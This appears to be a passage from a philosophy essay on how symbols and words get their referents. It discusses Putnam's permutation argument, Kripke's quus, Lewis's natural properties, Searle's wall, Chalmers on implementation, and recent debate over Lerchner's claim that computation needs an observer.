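The additions consist of four definitions:

- A *context* is a set of composite observations, all of them actual (Definition 37). Imaginary observations don't count, because they may be false.
- A *context operation* is a function that takes a context C and a set V of elements of a cognitive model and returns a subset of V (Definition 38).
- Combining an interpretation *I* with a context C gives a new interpretation. It assigns to each string x the smallest subset of *I*(x) that a context operation can obtain using C (Definition 40).
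- An interpretation is *effective* if every string in the language has exactly one denotation under it (Definition 36).

According to Xing, the name "Hamlet" can denote the book that Shakespeare wrote around 1600, a copy printed in 2000, the world that Shakespeare imagined, the world that a film director imagines, a performance, or a DVD of that performance. Without a context, *I*("Hamlet") contains all of these. If Ana says "I left Hamlet on the bus", a good context operation would discard the worlds and the performance. Someone who remembers what she was carrying could then choose between the printed copy and the DVD.

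The number of possibilities grows quickly with the length of a phrase. If each word in a three-word phrase has four denotations, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways to choose one for each word, even before counting the different ways to combine them. Xing thinks that even "Socrates" has many denotations. In "If Socrates had not lived in ancient Greece", the name denotes a man in an imaginary world, and Xing holds that things in different worlds are never identical. Many philosophers would reject this example. Saul Kripke argued that a proper name designates the same individual in every possible world in which that individual exists. If he is right, "Socrates" denotes the same man in both worlds, and context isn't needed to determine which one is meant.

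Xing assumes that at any moment most speakers of a language accept a single interpretation of most of its expressions, apart from any context (Assumption 42). This *standard interpretation* supplies the list of possible denotations. It is enormous, because it includes every denotation that anyone assigns to an expression at that moment (Assumption 43). The two assumptions don't fit together very well. If a child thinks that "lamp" means "green thing", the class of green things becomes one of the word's standard denotations, although most people would call this a mistake. Contexts then have to remove errors as well as unintended meanings.

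Xing leaves the detailed study of context operations to others and assumes that suitable ones exist. Under Assumption 39, there is always a unique smallest set that context operations can reach from a given context and set of denotations. Taken literally, this is true but useless, because Definition 38 allows any function of the right type, including one that discards everything. The smallest set is therefore always ∅, and every string loses all its denotations. If we require at least one denotation to survive, one function can keep only Ana's book and another only her DVD, so there is no unique smallest set. The assumption needs a class of context operations that use the context *correctly*, and Xing doesn't define one.

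According to Assumption 41, some context will make any interpretation effective. This fails for the comma, which has no possible denotations, although Xing could easily exempt such strings. "Hamlet dies in *Hamlet*" is a harder case. A context operation takes only the context and the name's possible denotations as inputs. Both occurrences of the name have the same possible denotations, so within one context the operation must return the same result for both, even though the first refers to the character and the second to the play. To distinguish them, either the context has to change partway through the sentence or the operation must also take the word's position as an input.

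### Who selects the context operation?

For some words, the rule that determines the referent is easy to state. In *Demonstratives*, the philosopher David Kaplan (1977) studied *indexicals*, words such as "I", "here" and "that" whose referent depends on the context of use. "I" refers to the speaker. A man who says "I" refers to himself even if he believes he is Napoleon or points at someone else. "Here", in its most common use, refers to the place of the utterance. Kaplan calls "I" and this use of "here" *pure indexicals*, because the rules of the language determine their referents without gestures or further intentions.

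Kaplan's contexts contain much less than Xing's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals*, each has at least a speaker, a time, a location and a possible world. A word's *character* is a rule, set once and for all by convention, that determines its *content* in each context. So "I" has the same character for everyone, but its content is Mary when Mary speaks and John when John speaks. This differs from ambiguity, because an ambiguous word like "bank" has a short list of conventional meanings, while "you" has one conventional meaning that can yield a different person on every occasion. Xing treats pronouns similarly, since "he" denotes a context operation that narrows down a set of male animals.

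A computer could apply Kaplan's rule for "I" without understanding anything. Given a log of who typed each message, it could replace every "I" with the right name. In the recorded message "I am not here now", "now" presumably refers to the time of playback, but a programmer could write a rule for that too. A more serious limitation is that the rule settles the referent only after something else has settled which word the speaker used. Kaplan grants in a footnote that a speaker's intentions determine whether a particular sound is the pronoun "I" or a nickname for Irving.

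It is harder to say what fixes the reference of "that". Kaplan first held that the word needs a demonstration, typically a pointing gesture, but in 1989 he decided that the speaker's intention to point at a particular thing matters instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes problems for both views. A vague gesture can include many objects, and a speaker's intentions can conflict. For example, someone might say "he", intending to refer both to Joe and to the man she is pointing at, without realizing that the man isn't Joe.

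Other philosophers have tried to explain reference without the speaker's intentions. Howard Wettstein proposed that the referent depends on the cues that a competent and attentive listener would take the speaker to be using. Una Stojnić and others argue that linguistic conventions alone determine the referent. In "Phil tickled Stanley. Liz poked him," "him" is Stanley if the second sentence describes a similar event, and Phil if it describes the result of the tickling. Stojnić counts these relations between sentences as part of the language, along with pointing gestures. Critics reply that a listener still has to work out which relation the speaker had in mind. Some philosophers suspect that no single mechanism covers all cases.

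If intentions fix the referent of "that", they must already be about that referent, so this account explains the aboutness of a word by relying on the aboutness of a thought. Selecting the referent still needn't take understanding, since a program might guess very accurately what Ana means by "that" from statistical patterns in what people say and where they look. On the intentionalist account, however, the program's guess is right because it matches what Ana meant, so the standard of correctness may depend on someone who understands.

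A context operation only selects from a list. If *I*("left lamp") doesn't contain the left lamp, no context can add it, because the output must be a subset of the input. So contexts can reduce ambiguity, but they can't explain how strings came to have denotations.

### The permutation argument

Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher, argued in the late 1970s and early 1980s that this problem is much worse than it looks. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, set out to refute him, and began with a case in which words clearly do acquire referents. A detective says that Jack the Ripper did certain things. If exactly one person did them, the new name refers to that person. The method also works for several names at once, as when the detective says that Jack and a partner called Jill committed the murders together. But it requires the rest of the detective's vocabulary to have referents already.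 Lewis uses the term *global descriptivism* for the view that the method applies to the whole vocabulary at once, so that all our words refer to whatever makes our total theory of the world true. The problem with this view is that far too many ways of assigning referents to words would make a theory true.

One version of Putnam's argument, the permutation argument, has three premises:

1. Whatever gives the strings of a language their denotations does so only by settling which sentences are true.
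2. Take an interpretation that makes the right sentences true, and rearrange the things in the model so that each thing has exactly one counterpart. Replacing every denotation by its counterpart gives an interpretation that makes exactly the same sentences true.
3. If the rearrangement moves something that a string denotes, the new interpretation differs from the old one.

It follows that nothing determines which of the two interpretations is correct.

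Premise 2 is mathematical, and we can check it on the two-lamp model. In that model, the left lamp L1 = {a1, a2} is red at moment 1 and green at moment 2, while the right lamp L2 = {a3, a4} is green at both. If we swap each recording with the one the other pixel made at the same moment, a1 changes places with a3 and a2 with a4, so L1 becomes L2 and L2 becomes L1. The other denotations change as follows.

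| String | Original denotation | Denotation after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| "lamp" | {L1, L2} | {L1, L2} |
| "left" | All nonempty sets of recordings from pixel 1 | All nonempty sets of recordings from pixel 2 |
| "red" | { {a1} } | { {a3} } |
| "green" | { {a2}, {a3}, {a4}, {a3, a4} } | { {a4}, {a1}, {a2}, {a1, a2} } |
| "left lamp" | {L1} | {L2} |
| "red lamp" | {L1} | {L2} |

The last two rows use the overlap rule f, under which a lamp counts as red if it shares a recording with some red instance. We have to carry this operation across as well. Write s for the swap. The new operation is

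f\*(X, Y) = s( f( s(X), s(Y) ) )

The function f\* undoes the swap on its inputs by swapping again, applies the old operation, and swaps the output. For "red lamp", the inputs after the swap are { {a3} } and {L1, L2}. Undoing the swap gives { {a1} } and {L1, L2}, the overlap rule gives {L1}, and swapping again gives {L2}. In this case f\* is the same function as f, because two sets share a member after the swap exactly when they shared one before.

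"The left lamp is a red lamp" is true on the original interpretation, because both phrases pick out L1, and true after the swap, because both pick out L2. "The right lamp is a red lamp" is false both times. "Every lamp is a green lamp" and "There are two lamps" are true both times. Every other sentence also keeps its truth value, because that value depends on how the denotations are related, and the recipe carries all the relations and operations across along with the things they apply to.

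a3 can count as an instance of red even though it is a recording of green light. Suppose the language has an operation that gives a recording's result. Our recipe replaces it with one that gives the result of the recording's partner. The partner of a3 is a1, so "Every red instance has the result red" remains true.

Imaginary observations don't fix one meaning either. We can extend the swap to all possible recordings by exchanging the pixels and, at moment 1 only, exchanging red and green. Suppose someone falsely claims that the right lamp was red at moment 1. The claim's original content is an imaginary recording of red from pixel 2, which a3 refutes. After the swap, its content is an imaginary recording of green from pixel 1, which a1 refutes. Contexts don't fix one meaning either, because if "that" denotes a context operation, the recipe replaces the operation with one that returns the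 right lamp when Ana points at the left lamp.

The powers-of-two reading of the pq-system is a similar case, with numbers in place of lamps.

Putnam showed that fixing the truth value of every sentence in every possible world doesn't fix what the words denote. He reinterpreted the words of the sentence "A cat is on a mat" differently for different worlds. If a world has at least one cat on a mat and also at least one cherry on a tree, "cat" denotes cherries there and "mat" denotes trees. If it has the cat on the mat but no tree with a cherry on it, both words keep their usual denotations. In all other worlds, they denote things that make the sentence false. The sentence then has its usual truth value in every possible world, even though "cat" denotes cherries in many of them.

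Premises 2 and 3 seem secure, so anyone who thinks that "left lamp" really denotes the left lamp has to reject premise 1. Something other than the truth of sentences must help fix denotations.

### Plus and quus

Kripke raised a parallel problem about rules in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. The *quus* function gives x + y if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise, so all her past answers fit both plus and quus. If someone asks her for 68 + 57, she will say 125. Kripke asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus, so that 125 is correct and 5 is not.

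A speaker could say that she learned to add by combining two heaps and counting the result. A skeptic will ask how she knows that by "count" she didn't mean some process that agrees with counting only for small heaps. She could point out that she has always been disposed to answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57. But she is also disposed to make mistakes, and some numbers are too long for her to read out in a lifetime. A rule is also supposed to determine what she ought to say, which may differ from what she is disposed to say.

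Plus and quus disagree about whether "68 + 57 = 125" is true, whereas the two interpretations of the lamps agree about every sentence. So no further sentences could distinguish between the lamp interpretations, but further calculations could count against quus, though a similar function with a higher threshold would always fit. The rules of the pq-system also exclude quus as a reading of `p`, because they generate a theorem with groups of 68, 57 and 125 hyphens that quus would make false. But Kripke's skeptic can ask why a person who derives theorems counts as following those rules rather than rules that change for long strings.

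### Causes and "just more theory"

An obvious reply to Putnam is that "left lamp" denotes the left lamp because that lamp, and not the right one, caused people to use the phrase, so the swapped interpretation is wrong. Putnam answered that this causal theory is just more theory, a further set of sentences in which we can reinterpret "cause" in the same way as "red". After the swap, "The left lamp caused people to say 'left lamp'" is still true, because "caused" now denotes a relation between the right lamp and what people said.

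Lewis replies that Putnam has misunderstood the proposal, which requires an interpretation to fit the causal facts, not just to make the causal theory true. The swapped interpretation doesn't fit those facts, because it assigns "left lamp" to something that didn't cause its use, even though it makes all the sentences about causes true. Michael Devitt had already made a similar reply. Lewis adds that Putnam's side can always win the debate by asking what the words in the latest answer refer to. A causal theory could be correct, and could explain why its own words have referents, even if its defenders never satisfied a determined challenger.

 

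Lewis's reply seems right, but it shows only that a causal constraint could work, not that any particular one does. A defender of Putnam can still ask for an account of the causal relation that is both plausible and detailed enough to select a single denotation. *The Metalinguistic Perspective in Mathematics* argues that the appeal to causal chains misses the point, because the troublesome permutations respect every constraint on the speakers, including causal ones. The permutations would respect a constraint on which sentences speakers accept, but only one of the two interpretations satisfies a constraint that links a phrase directly to the lamp that caused its use.

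Lewis thinks Putnam's argument is tempting because people assume that they alone decide what their words refer to. If they did, any constraint on reference would be something they had stipulated, and a stipulation is more theory. Lewis concludes that some of what fixes reference must lie outside anything speakers say or think. Adding more information to an agent's cognitive model therefore won't be enough to fix what the model refers to.

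### Natural properties

Although Lewis defended causal theorists against Putnam, he preferred a different constraint, which he took from G. H. Merrill. Most classes are arbitrary collections, but some reflect real similarities, and Lewis holds that the more natural classes are more *eligible* to be what our words denote. The silver things are a more eligible class than the metal things, followed by the green things and then the "grue" things. ("Grue", an adjective invented by Nelson Goodman, applies roughly to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things not examined before it.) The most eligible properties are the fundamental ones of physics, such as mass and charge, and other properties are more eligible the more briefly they can be defined in terms of these. The correct interpretation is the one that best balances the eligibility of the denotations against the truth of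 what people say.

Lewis's approach works well against our swapped interpretation. Under the extended swap, "red" applies to green recordings at moment 1 and red recordings at moment 2, which makes it much like "grue". The original interpretation makes the same sentences true with more natural denotations, so Lewis's approach favors it. The approach also favors plus over quus, if addition is the more natural function.

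Choosing the most natural interpretation doesn't always settle on one meaning. *The Metalinguistic Perspective in Mathematics* describes a language with two names, "a" and "b", and a single relation symbol, "R". On one interpretation, "a" is Janet, "b" is John, and "R" means "is below". On another, "a" is John, "b" is Janet, and "R" means "is above". Neither seems simpler or more natural. The same problem arises for two lamps that are always green if we swap their names and exchange "left of" with "right of". Lewis accepts that some moderate indeterminacy will remain, but mixing up two lamps seems worse than moderate. A causal link between each name and its lamp would help where naturalness wouldn't.

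Putnam called Lewis's elite classes "spooky". Lewis replied that physicists already try to discover which properties are fundamental, so the idea is not unscientific. This is a reasonable defense of natural properties, but it doesn't explain why a word should tend to denote one. For that, Lewis mostly argues that reference is determinate, so something must constrain it, and naturalness would suffice.

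### Radical interpretation

In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Donald Davidson asked how someone could interpret a completely unfamiliar language. He imagined an interpreter who can tell which sentences speakers hold true, and in what circumstances. If Kurt and his neighbors accept "Es regnet" when it is raining near them and not otherwise, that is evidence that the sentence is true when it is raining nearby. The interpreter also has to assume that the speakers are mostly right, a policy known as the *principle of charity*. Otherwise any sentence could mean anything, provided the speakers had strange enough beliefs.

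This evidence concerns whole sentences, so the permutation argument applies to it. Davidson accepted this consequence because he thought a theory of meaning has to get the truth conditions of sentences right, and the denotations of words are only a means of doing so. If two assignments work equally well, he saw no further question about which is correct. Xing can't easily say this, because denotations are the foundation of Xing's theory. It would also be odd to construct L1 so carefully from recordings if "left lamp" might just as well denote L2.

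Lewis's own *Radical Interpretation* (1974) asks how all the physical facts about a man called Karl determine what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. The answer has to make Karl broadly rational, with beliefs that make sense given his experience. The physical facts are supposed to settle this whether or not anyone studies Karl. They are much richer evidence than a list of accepted sentences because they include the causes of his behavior. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis says it would be better to begin with beliefs and desires and then move on to language, but he expects the indeterminacy to reappear in beliefs and desires. If "left lamp" can denote the wrong lamp, a belief might be about the wrong lamp too.

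### Do measurement functions block the swap?

Unlike Putnam's models, Xing's include the measurement functions that turn incoming signals into recorded values. After the swap, "red" denotes the set containing {a3}, although the camera made a3 in response to green light. This looks like a good reason to reject the swapped interpretation.

The answer depends on what we take a measurement function to be. In Definition 6 it is a mathematical function, so we can treat it as a set of signal-value pairs and reinterpret it under the swap like any other function. "The camera measured red light at the left pixel" will still be true after the swap, because "measured" and "red light" will have new denotations too. If Xing added an axiom that red instances come from red light, we could reinterpret that as well. Putnam's "just more theory" reply works against anything we merely write into the formalism.

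But a real camera also responds to light, whether or not anyone has described how. If "red" has to denote the kind of recording that red light actually produces, the swapped interpretation is wrong for the reason Lewis gave. It makes the right sentences about measurement true without fitting the facts about measurement. Here the measurement functions do block the swap, but as causal facts about the camera, which the formal definition only describes.

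Even then, they only link light to recordings. Something else has to link recordings to the word "red", and Xing takes that link for granted. It is also unclear which part of the causal chain the word denotes, since the lamp, the light and the state of the pixel all contribute to the recording. And no light reaches a camera from Hamlet or from the number five, so we can't use measurement to choose between the addition and powers-of-two readings of the pq-system.

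Suppose a second camera has its color sensor wired backward, so that it stores "red" for green light and "green" for red light. If it faces a left lamp that turns from green to red and a right lamp that stays red, its stored table will be identical to the original camera's. A formal system will process both tables in the same way, because its rules depend only on the shapes of the symbols. Yet "red" comes from red light in one table and green light in the other, because the cameras are wired differently and face different lamps.

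## Whether symbols and computation depend on an outside interpreter

The example of the two cameras assumed that a computer contains symbols and left only the meaning of "red" in doubt. John Searle came to think that even this assumes too much. A chip contains voltages, and he denies that physics makes any voltage a symbol. If he is right, a formal system needs an outside interpreter both to treat its physical states as symbols and to give those symbols meanings.

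### Searle's wall

Searle's 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, starts from the fact that people can build computers out of almost anything. An engineer can assign 0 and 1 to two voltages, to the positions of cogs, or, in an example from the philosopher Ned Block, to gates that cats pull open when they strain after mice. Supporters of the computer model of the mind found this encouraging and compared computers to carburetors, which can be brass or steel. Searle replies that we define a carburetor by its physical effects, which limit what it can be made of, but we define a computer by an assignment of 0s and 1s, and people can assign those to anything.

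Searle's famous example is the wall behind him as he speaks. He claims that the wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements has the same structure as WordStar, a word processor popular in the 1980s. Under that description, the wall is running WordStar. If the wall is big enough, it is running every program, including any program that the brain runs.

Two arguments here are easy to confuse. One is that computation is trivial because everything computes everything. The other is that syntax isn't intrinsic to physics, because a physical state counts as a symbol only relative to someone who treats it as one. Preston points out that Searle considered the second more fundamental. Searle expects that a better definition of computation, one that mentions causal relations among a program's states, would exclude the wall, but he doesn't think it would answer the second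 argument. He compares this to finding natural objects shaped like chairs, which wouldn't function as chairs until somebody used them that way.

In The New York Review of Books, Searle put the point more cautiously. He wrote that nobody had yet given a clear sense to the question of whether brains are "intrinsically" digital computers, but that somebody still might. This version of his point is a challenge that his opponents can try to meet.

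### Putnam's theorem

Searle asserts without argument that the wall contains the right pattern. Hilary Putnam had already argued for something similar in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), even though he had popularized the comparison between minds and programs in the 1960s. His theorem is that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. A *finite automaton* is a machine with a finite number of states and a rule that determines which state comes next. An *open* system is one that outside influences such as light and gravity can reach. Putnam assumes that these influences keep changing the system, so that it is never in exactly the same physical state twice.

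A traffic-light controller changes state once a minute, from green to amber to red and back to green. Over six minutes, a rock on a hillside passes through six different physical states, r1 to r6. To show that the rock implements the controller, we write the two histories side by side.

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | green | amber | red | green | amber | red |
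| Rock | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 | r5 | r6 |

We then define the rock's "green" state as "r1 or r4", its "amber" state as "r2 or r5", and its "red" state as "r3 or r6". Whenever the rock is in its green state, it goes into its amber state a minute later, and the other transitions also follow the controller's rule. The laws of physics and the outside influences on the rock made r2 follow r1, so these transitions aren't coincidences.

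We used only the fact that the rock's six states differ. If we had wanted a machine that alternates between on and off, we could have defined "on" as "r1 or r3 or r5" and "off" as the rest.

We built the mapping after the fact. We had to know the controller's whole run before we could say which states of the rock were green. The definition doesn't specify r7's color, so we have to work out the controller's seventh state ourselves and then add r7 to the right list. Haugeland's favored reading of the mystery machine did much better, since it could be used to predict the next token before the machine printed it.

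The controller in this example has no inputs. Putnam's result is weaker for automata with inputs and outputs, because a rock usually won't produce the right outputs. But he argued that anything with the right outward behavior implements every automaton that has that behavior, whatever its internal workings. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, quote his conclusion that functionalism (the view that a mental state is defined by its role in a system) would "imply behaviourism". Bishop also uses the theorem in an argument he calls "Dancing with Pixies". If running the right program were enough for consciousness, and every rock runs every program, then rocks would be conscious. By the same reasoning, if running the right program were enough for a system to interpret its own symbols, every rock would interpret its own symbols.

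### Chalmers on what implementation requires

Suppose the controller has a pedestrian button, and the light stays green until somebody presses it. One day somebody presses it in minute 3. Putnam's method can still match the rock to what the controller did that day. But the mapping doesn't cover what would have happened if nobody had pressed the button, as the controller's rule does.

The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a system must satisfy *counterfactual* conditions to implement an automaton. For every state and input, including those that never occur, it must be true that the system would go into the right next state if it were in that state and received that input.

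Chalmers also saw that this condition isn't strong enough. Suppose a rock contains a process that works as a clock, reliably passing through the same sequence of states whatever else happens, and a part that works as a dial, staying wherever someone sets it. We let each dial setting stand for one starting state of an automaton without inputs. We then map each combination of dial setting and clock reading to the state that the automaton would have reached by that time. This mapping satisfies all the counterfactuals, even though the rock isn't doing anything interesting.

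Chalmers therefore added a requirement about structure. In a *combinatorial-state automaton*, each state is a list of values (s1, s2, …, sn), and the rule for each value depends on the others. A physical system implements one only if it has a separate part for each position in the list and those parts affect one another as the rules specify. A memory of only 100 bits has 2^100 possible states, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Putnam's method could assign a physical state of the whole rock to each memory state that occurs in a run. Chalmers's requirement is much harder to meet, because the rock would need 100 distinct parts that behave correctly from every one of the possible states, and there is no reason to think that a rock or a wall has such parts.

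This disposes of the wall, I think most people would agree, or at least of any easy claim that the wall runs WordStar.

It doesn't yet answer his argument about observers. To address that argument, we need a device that meets all of Chalmers's conditions and still leaves something for an observer to decide.

### The gate that is both AND and OR

Bishop and Nasuto take such a device from work by Spencer and colleagues. It is a logic gate with two inputs and one output.

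| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 volts | 0 volts | 0 volts |
| 0 volts | 5 volts | 0 volts |
| 5 volts | 0 volts | 0 volts |
| 5 volts | 5 volts | 5 volts |

A logic gate might output 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts for every other combination of inputs. If 5 volts means "true", the output is true only when both inputs are, so the gate computes AND. If 0 volts means "true", the output is true when at least one input is, so the same gate computes OR. This description already covers every possible input, so no further counterfactuals about the gate's output could settle which function it computes.

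Bishop and Nasuto think that more complex circuits allow fewer consistent readings, but always more than one. Suppose that, when we read high voltage as 1, a chip adds four-bit numbers and drops any carry beyond the fourth bit. If we read high voltage as 0 instead, each pattern of voltages that stood for x now stands for 15 − x. To enter 2 and 3 on the new reading, we use the patterns that stood for 13 and 12. On the old reading, the chip adds 13 and 12 to get 25 and drops the carry, leaving 9. The pattern for 9 stands for 6 on the new reading. In general, the chip now computes a + b + 1, again without the carry.

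An observer therefore has to decide whether the chip is an adder, but cannot read it as WordStar. Both readings group the voltages in the same way and give the same result for each combination. Even AND and OR describe the same fact here, since "the output is high only if both inputs are high" is equivalent to "the output is low if at least one input is low". The example supports Searle's view that the names of the states come from an observer, but it gives no reason to think that the grouping does too.

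### Piccinini's mechanisms

Gualtiero Piccinini's *mechanistic account* of computation centers on how physical states are grouped into digits. As Dewhurst summarizes it, computation is the manipulation of strings of digits by processors, and two digits belong to the same type if any given type of processor manipulates them in the same way. The digits don't have to represent anything. In a typical chip, 4.9 volts and 5.1 volts are the same digit because the next gate responds to both in the same way. Engineers chose the threshold, but the finished gate responds without them. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, emphasize that on this account the labels "0" and "1" are arbitrary, but the grouping of physical states into digit types is not.

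Piccinini also requires that the mechanism have the function of computing. This excludes rocks, and it explains how a computer can make mistakes. If a broken wire makes an adding chip give 4 for 2 + 3, the chip has miscalculated, because its function is to add. The rock on the hillside can't miscalculate, since we adjust the mapping to fit whatever it does.

Where functions come from is less clear. A chip gets its function from designers and users, so the account still depends on outside people, though as makers instead of interpreters. A brain presumably gets its functions from natural selection. Bishop and Nasuto object that selection favors physical mechanisms that help an organism survive, without picking out one computational description of them. The gate example shows that they are right about labels, but Piccinini's account doesn't require natural selection to determine those. Coelho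 Mollo's *Against computational perspectivalism* defends function-based accounts like Piccinini's against views that make computation depend on an observer's perspective.

### Lerchner's abstraction fallacy

The argument about observers returned in March 2026 in a new form. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, uses it to argue that running a program could never make a machine conscious. (Alexander Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, but he presents the conclusions as his own.) His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

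1. A machine implements a computation only under a mapping *f* from its physical states to abstract states. If physics takes the machine from p to p′ while the program goes from A to A′, then *f*(p) = A and *f*(p′) = A′.
2. At the scale of chips and cells, physics is continuous. A transistor can settle at a stable voltage, which Lerchner calls *discretization*, but physics doesn't assign such states to a finite set of symbols. He calls that further step *alphabetization*.
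3. Only an agent with concepts can alphabetize, and concepts come from experience. To form the concept of red, for example, an agent has to experience many red things and extract what they have in common. Lerchner calls this agent the *mapmaker*.
4. Every computation therefore presupposes a conscious mapmaker.
5. A process can't produce something that it presupposes, so computation can't produce the mapmaker's consciousness.

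The first two premises support a narrower conclusion, that physical states are symbols only for somebody who treats them as symbols. One could accept this and still reject Lerchner's conclusion about consciousness, or think that chips contain symbols without an outside interpreter and still doubt, for other reasons, that they are conscious. Lerchner allows that an artificial system might be conscious because of its physical makeup. He also grants that sensors and motors can solve the "referential aspect" of connecting a robot's symbols to the world, although he denies that they would give the robot any experience. So even on his view, a lack of consciousness doesn't by itself show that a machine's symbols fail to refer.

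### Objections to Lerchner

Premise 2 faces the most serious objection. Lerchner's example is a rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts, a physical event that makes no difference to the computation. He says this is because the mapmaker has classed the two voltages together. But if the next transistor responds to both voltages in the same way, it will keep doing so even if everyone forgets the classes.

Ma and Kanai develop this into a detailed reply. They distinguish giving names to states, which is arbitrary, from identifying states by what happens when someone intervenes on them. A name can't be empirically wrong, whereas a claim about the effects of an intervention can. They also describe a way to group states without naming them. Once we have fixed a system's inputs and outputs, two physical states belong together if they would lead to the same future behavior. In symbols, s and s′ belong together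 if

Out(s, w) = Out(s′, w) for every possible sequence of inputs w.

Lerchner offers an example meant to block replies of this kind. A device steps through a fixed sequence of voltages, which someone could read as a melody, as the same melody backward, or as a stream of stock prices. Ma and Kanai accept this about a single sequence but point out that a working mechanism has many possible sequences. Suppose one device composes each note from the note before, and another plays back a recording of the first device's output. If we change a voltage partway through, the composing device produces a different continuation, while the recording plays on as before. The two devices therefore differ in their organization, whether we call their states notes or prices.

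Lerchner answers that once anyone identifies a physical state as a "readout" or a "hidden state", a mapmaker has already "alphabetized" it, or assigned it a symbol. For the same reason, he doesn't think neural networks or analog chips are exceptions. Ma and Kanai respond that he confuses identifying a state by its effects with naming it, which seems right.

Bishop and Nasuto defend Lerchner by arguing that "the right causal organization" is a type that many systems could share, that types are abstract, and that a mapmaker still has to decide which systems belong to the type. But hearts and storms also belong to types, and so do the self-maintaining, metabolizing systems that Bishop and Nasuto think consciousness requires. If a cell can metabolize before anyone has the concept of metabolism, the abstractness of types is no reason to deny that a chip can compute before anyone classifies it.

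Ma and Kanai concede that their grouping is independent of observers only after somebody has fixed the system's boundary, its variables and the possible interventions. They don't claim that the system fixes these by itself, but they say that evidence constrains the choices, as it does elsewhere in science. This concession matters little for a chip with labeled pins, but for a brain it is harder to say where the inputs stop and the system begins.

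Premise 3 is doubtful for a different reason. Lerchner considers an algorithm that sorts data into clusters, and says that without an experience of red, its "red" cluster is only a dense region in a space of numbers. This assumes that having a concept requires experience, which is much of what is in dispute. People have a concept of infrared light although nobody can see it. Lerchner could reply that people build this concept from others, as he thinks they do when they imagine a flying red whale, but he would still have to show that the basic concepts must come from experience and not just from detection.

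Step 5 also needs premise 2. Only creatures with concepts can write down a theory of evolution, but evolution produced those creatures, so the process doesn't depend on anyone describing it. Lerchner would answer that evolution is a physical process and computation is only a description, but that returns to the question of whether chips really compute. In *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, Egan rejects a similar accusation of confusing the map with the territory. She says that a model is true of a system if the system has the properties the model attributes to it, and that one has to be careful about which features of the model attribute anything. Colors on a map may represent elevation, or they may just make the map easier to read. In a description of a chip, the labels "0" and "1" just help the reader, but the dependence of outputs on inputs is a property that the description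 attributes to the chip.

Lerchner separately argues that the content of a computation has no causal effect, since a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold and not because anything hurts. But a neuron also fires when its voltage crosses a threshold. Lerchner replies that in a living creature the experience is itself a physical state with causal power. A functionalist can say the same about computational states, so this argument doesn't favor either side until we know which physical states are experiences.

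Even if computation isn't enough for consciousness, it might still contribute to it. Bishop and Nasuto discuss Ron Chrisley's comparison with a McLaren racing car, which can't win a Grand Prix without a driver but may still be essential to winning. They reply that any contribution comes entirely from the underlying physical processes, and that "computation" is only a label for some of them. This reply again relies on the claim that computation is observer-relative.

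### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett gave interpreters an important role but didn't conclude that they invent the beliefs they attribute to a system. He distinguished three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. Someone taking the *physical stance* would calculate the behavior of its circuits. Someone taking the *design stance* would assume that the program works as its designers intended. Someone taking the *intentional stance*, as most opponents do, would assume that the computer knows the rules and wants to win, and would expect it to make a good move. For Dennett, a system has beliefs if people can reliably predict its behavior this way.

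The opponent is an outside interpreter but doesn't decide whether the predictions succeed. In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett illustrated this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off depending on their neighbors. A glider, a group of five cells, moves one cell diagonally every four steps. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, a complete record of 400 steps contains 400 million entries. If the grid is otherwise empty, the glider's starting position and the statement that it moves 100 cells southeast can replace all of them. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description shorter than a complete list of the data, whether or not anyone has noticed it.

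This gives another reason to dismiss the rock example. The rock's mapping to the traffic light grows by one entry every minute and never helps anyone predict anything. A description of the chip as an adder is short and covers sums that nobody has tried yet.

Searle had Dennett in mind when he attacked the idea that computational theories of the mind can get rid of little interpreters, or *homunculi*. Suppose a computer multiplies six by eight. We explain this by simpler operations such as addition, then by still simpler operations on binary digits, until we reach switches that flip between 0 and 1. Dennett argues that each level needs less intelligence than the one above, and the switches need none. Searle objects that somebody still has to treat the states of the switches as 0 and 1. This is a fair point about the numerals, but a switch has two stable states with different effects whatever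 we call them, and that may be enough for Dennett's purposes.

Searle and Dennett disagree more deeply about original intentionality. Dennett described a vending machine that accepts American quarters. Its owner moves it to Panama, where a local coin of the same size and weight also works. Accepting that coin would have been a mistake in the United States, but it is what the machine is for in Panama, even though nothing inside has changed. Dennett thought human mental states are similar, with natural selection in place of the owner, and he saw no need for a special kind of aboutness that people have and machines lack. Searle thought conscious people do have it. A better account of implementation won't settle this, because they could agree on every pattern in a system and still disagree about whether its states are about anything.

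### Who interprets a running program?

In Newell and Simon's sense, a computer interprets a program's instructions by carrying them out, but philosophers disagree about whether this involves meaning. *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems* (Müller, 2009) quotes Haugeland's view that we can make sense of a computer as executing a program only if we see its processor as responding to the program as meaningful. Müller disagrees, using Wittgenstein's distinction between *following* a rule, which requires understanding it, and merely *acting according to* one. He thinks a computer acts according to its program much as a vending machine responds to coins. He distinguishes physical, syntactical and symbolic levels of description, and holds that a computer can have the syntactical level without the symbolic one. However, he says that at the syntactical level physical objects "are taken to be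 tokens of a type", and Searle would ask who takes them that way.

The views come apart most clearly if we imagine an automatic weather station that keeps running after everyone who knew about it has died.

| View | Is the station still computing? | Who interprets its symbols? |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | Only relative to someone who treats its states as symbols | Its users did, and now nobody does |
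| Chalmers | Yes, because its causal structure is the same | Computing doesn't require anyone to |
| Piccinini | Yes, if it still has its function | Computing doesn't require anyone to |
| Lerchner | No, there are only physical events | Nobody, without a mapmaker |
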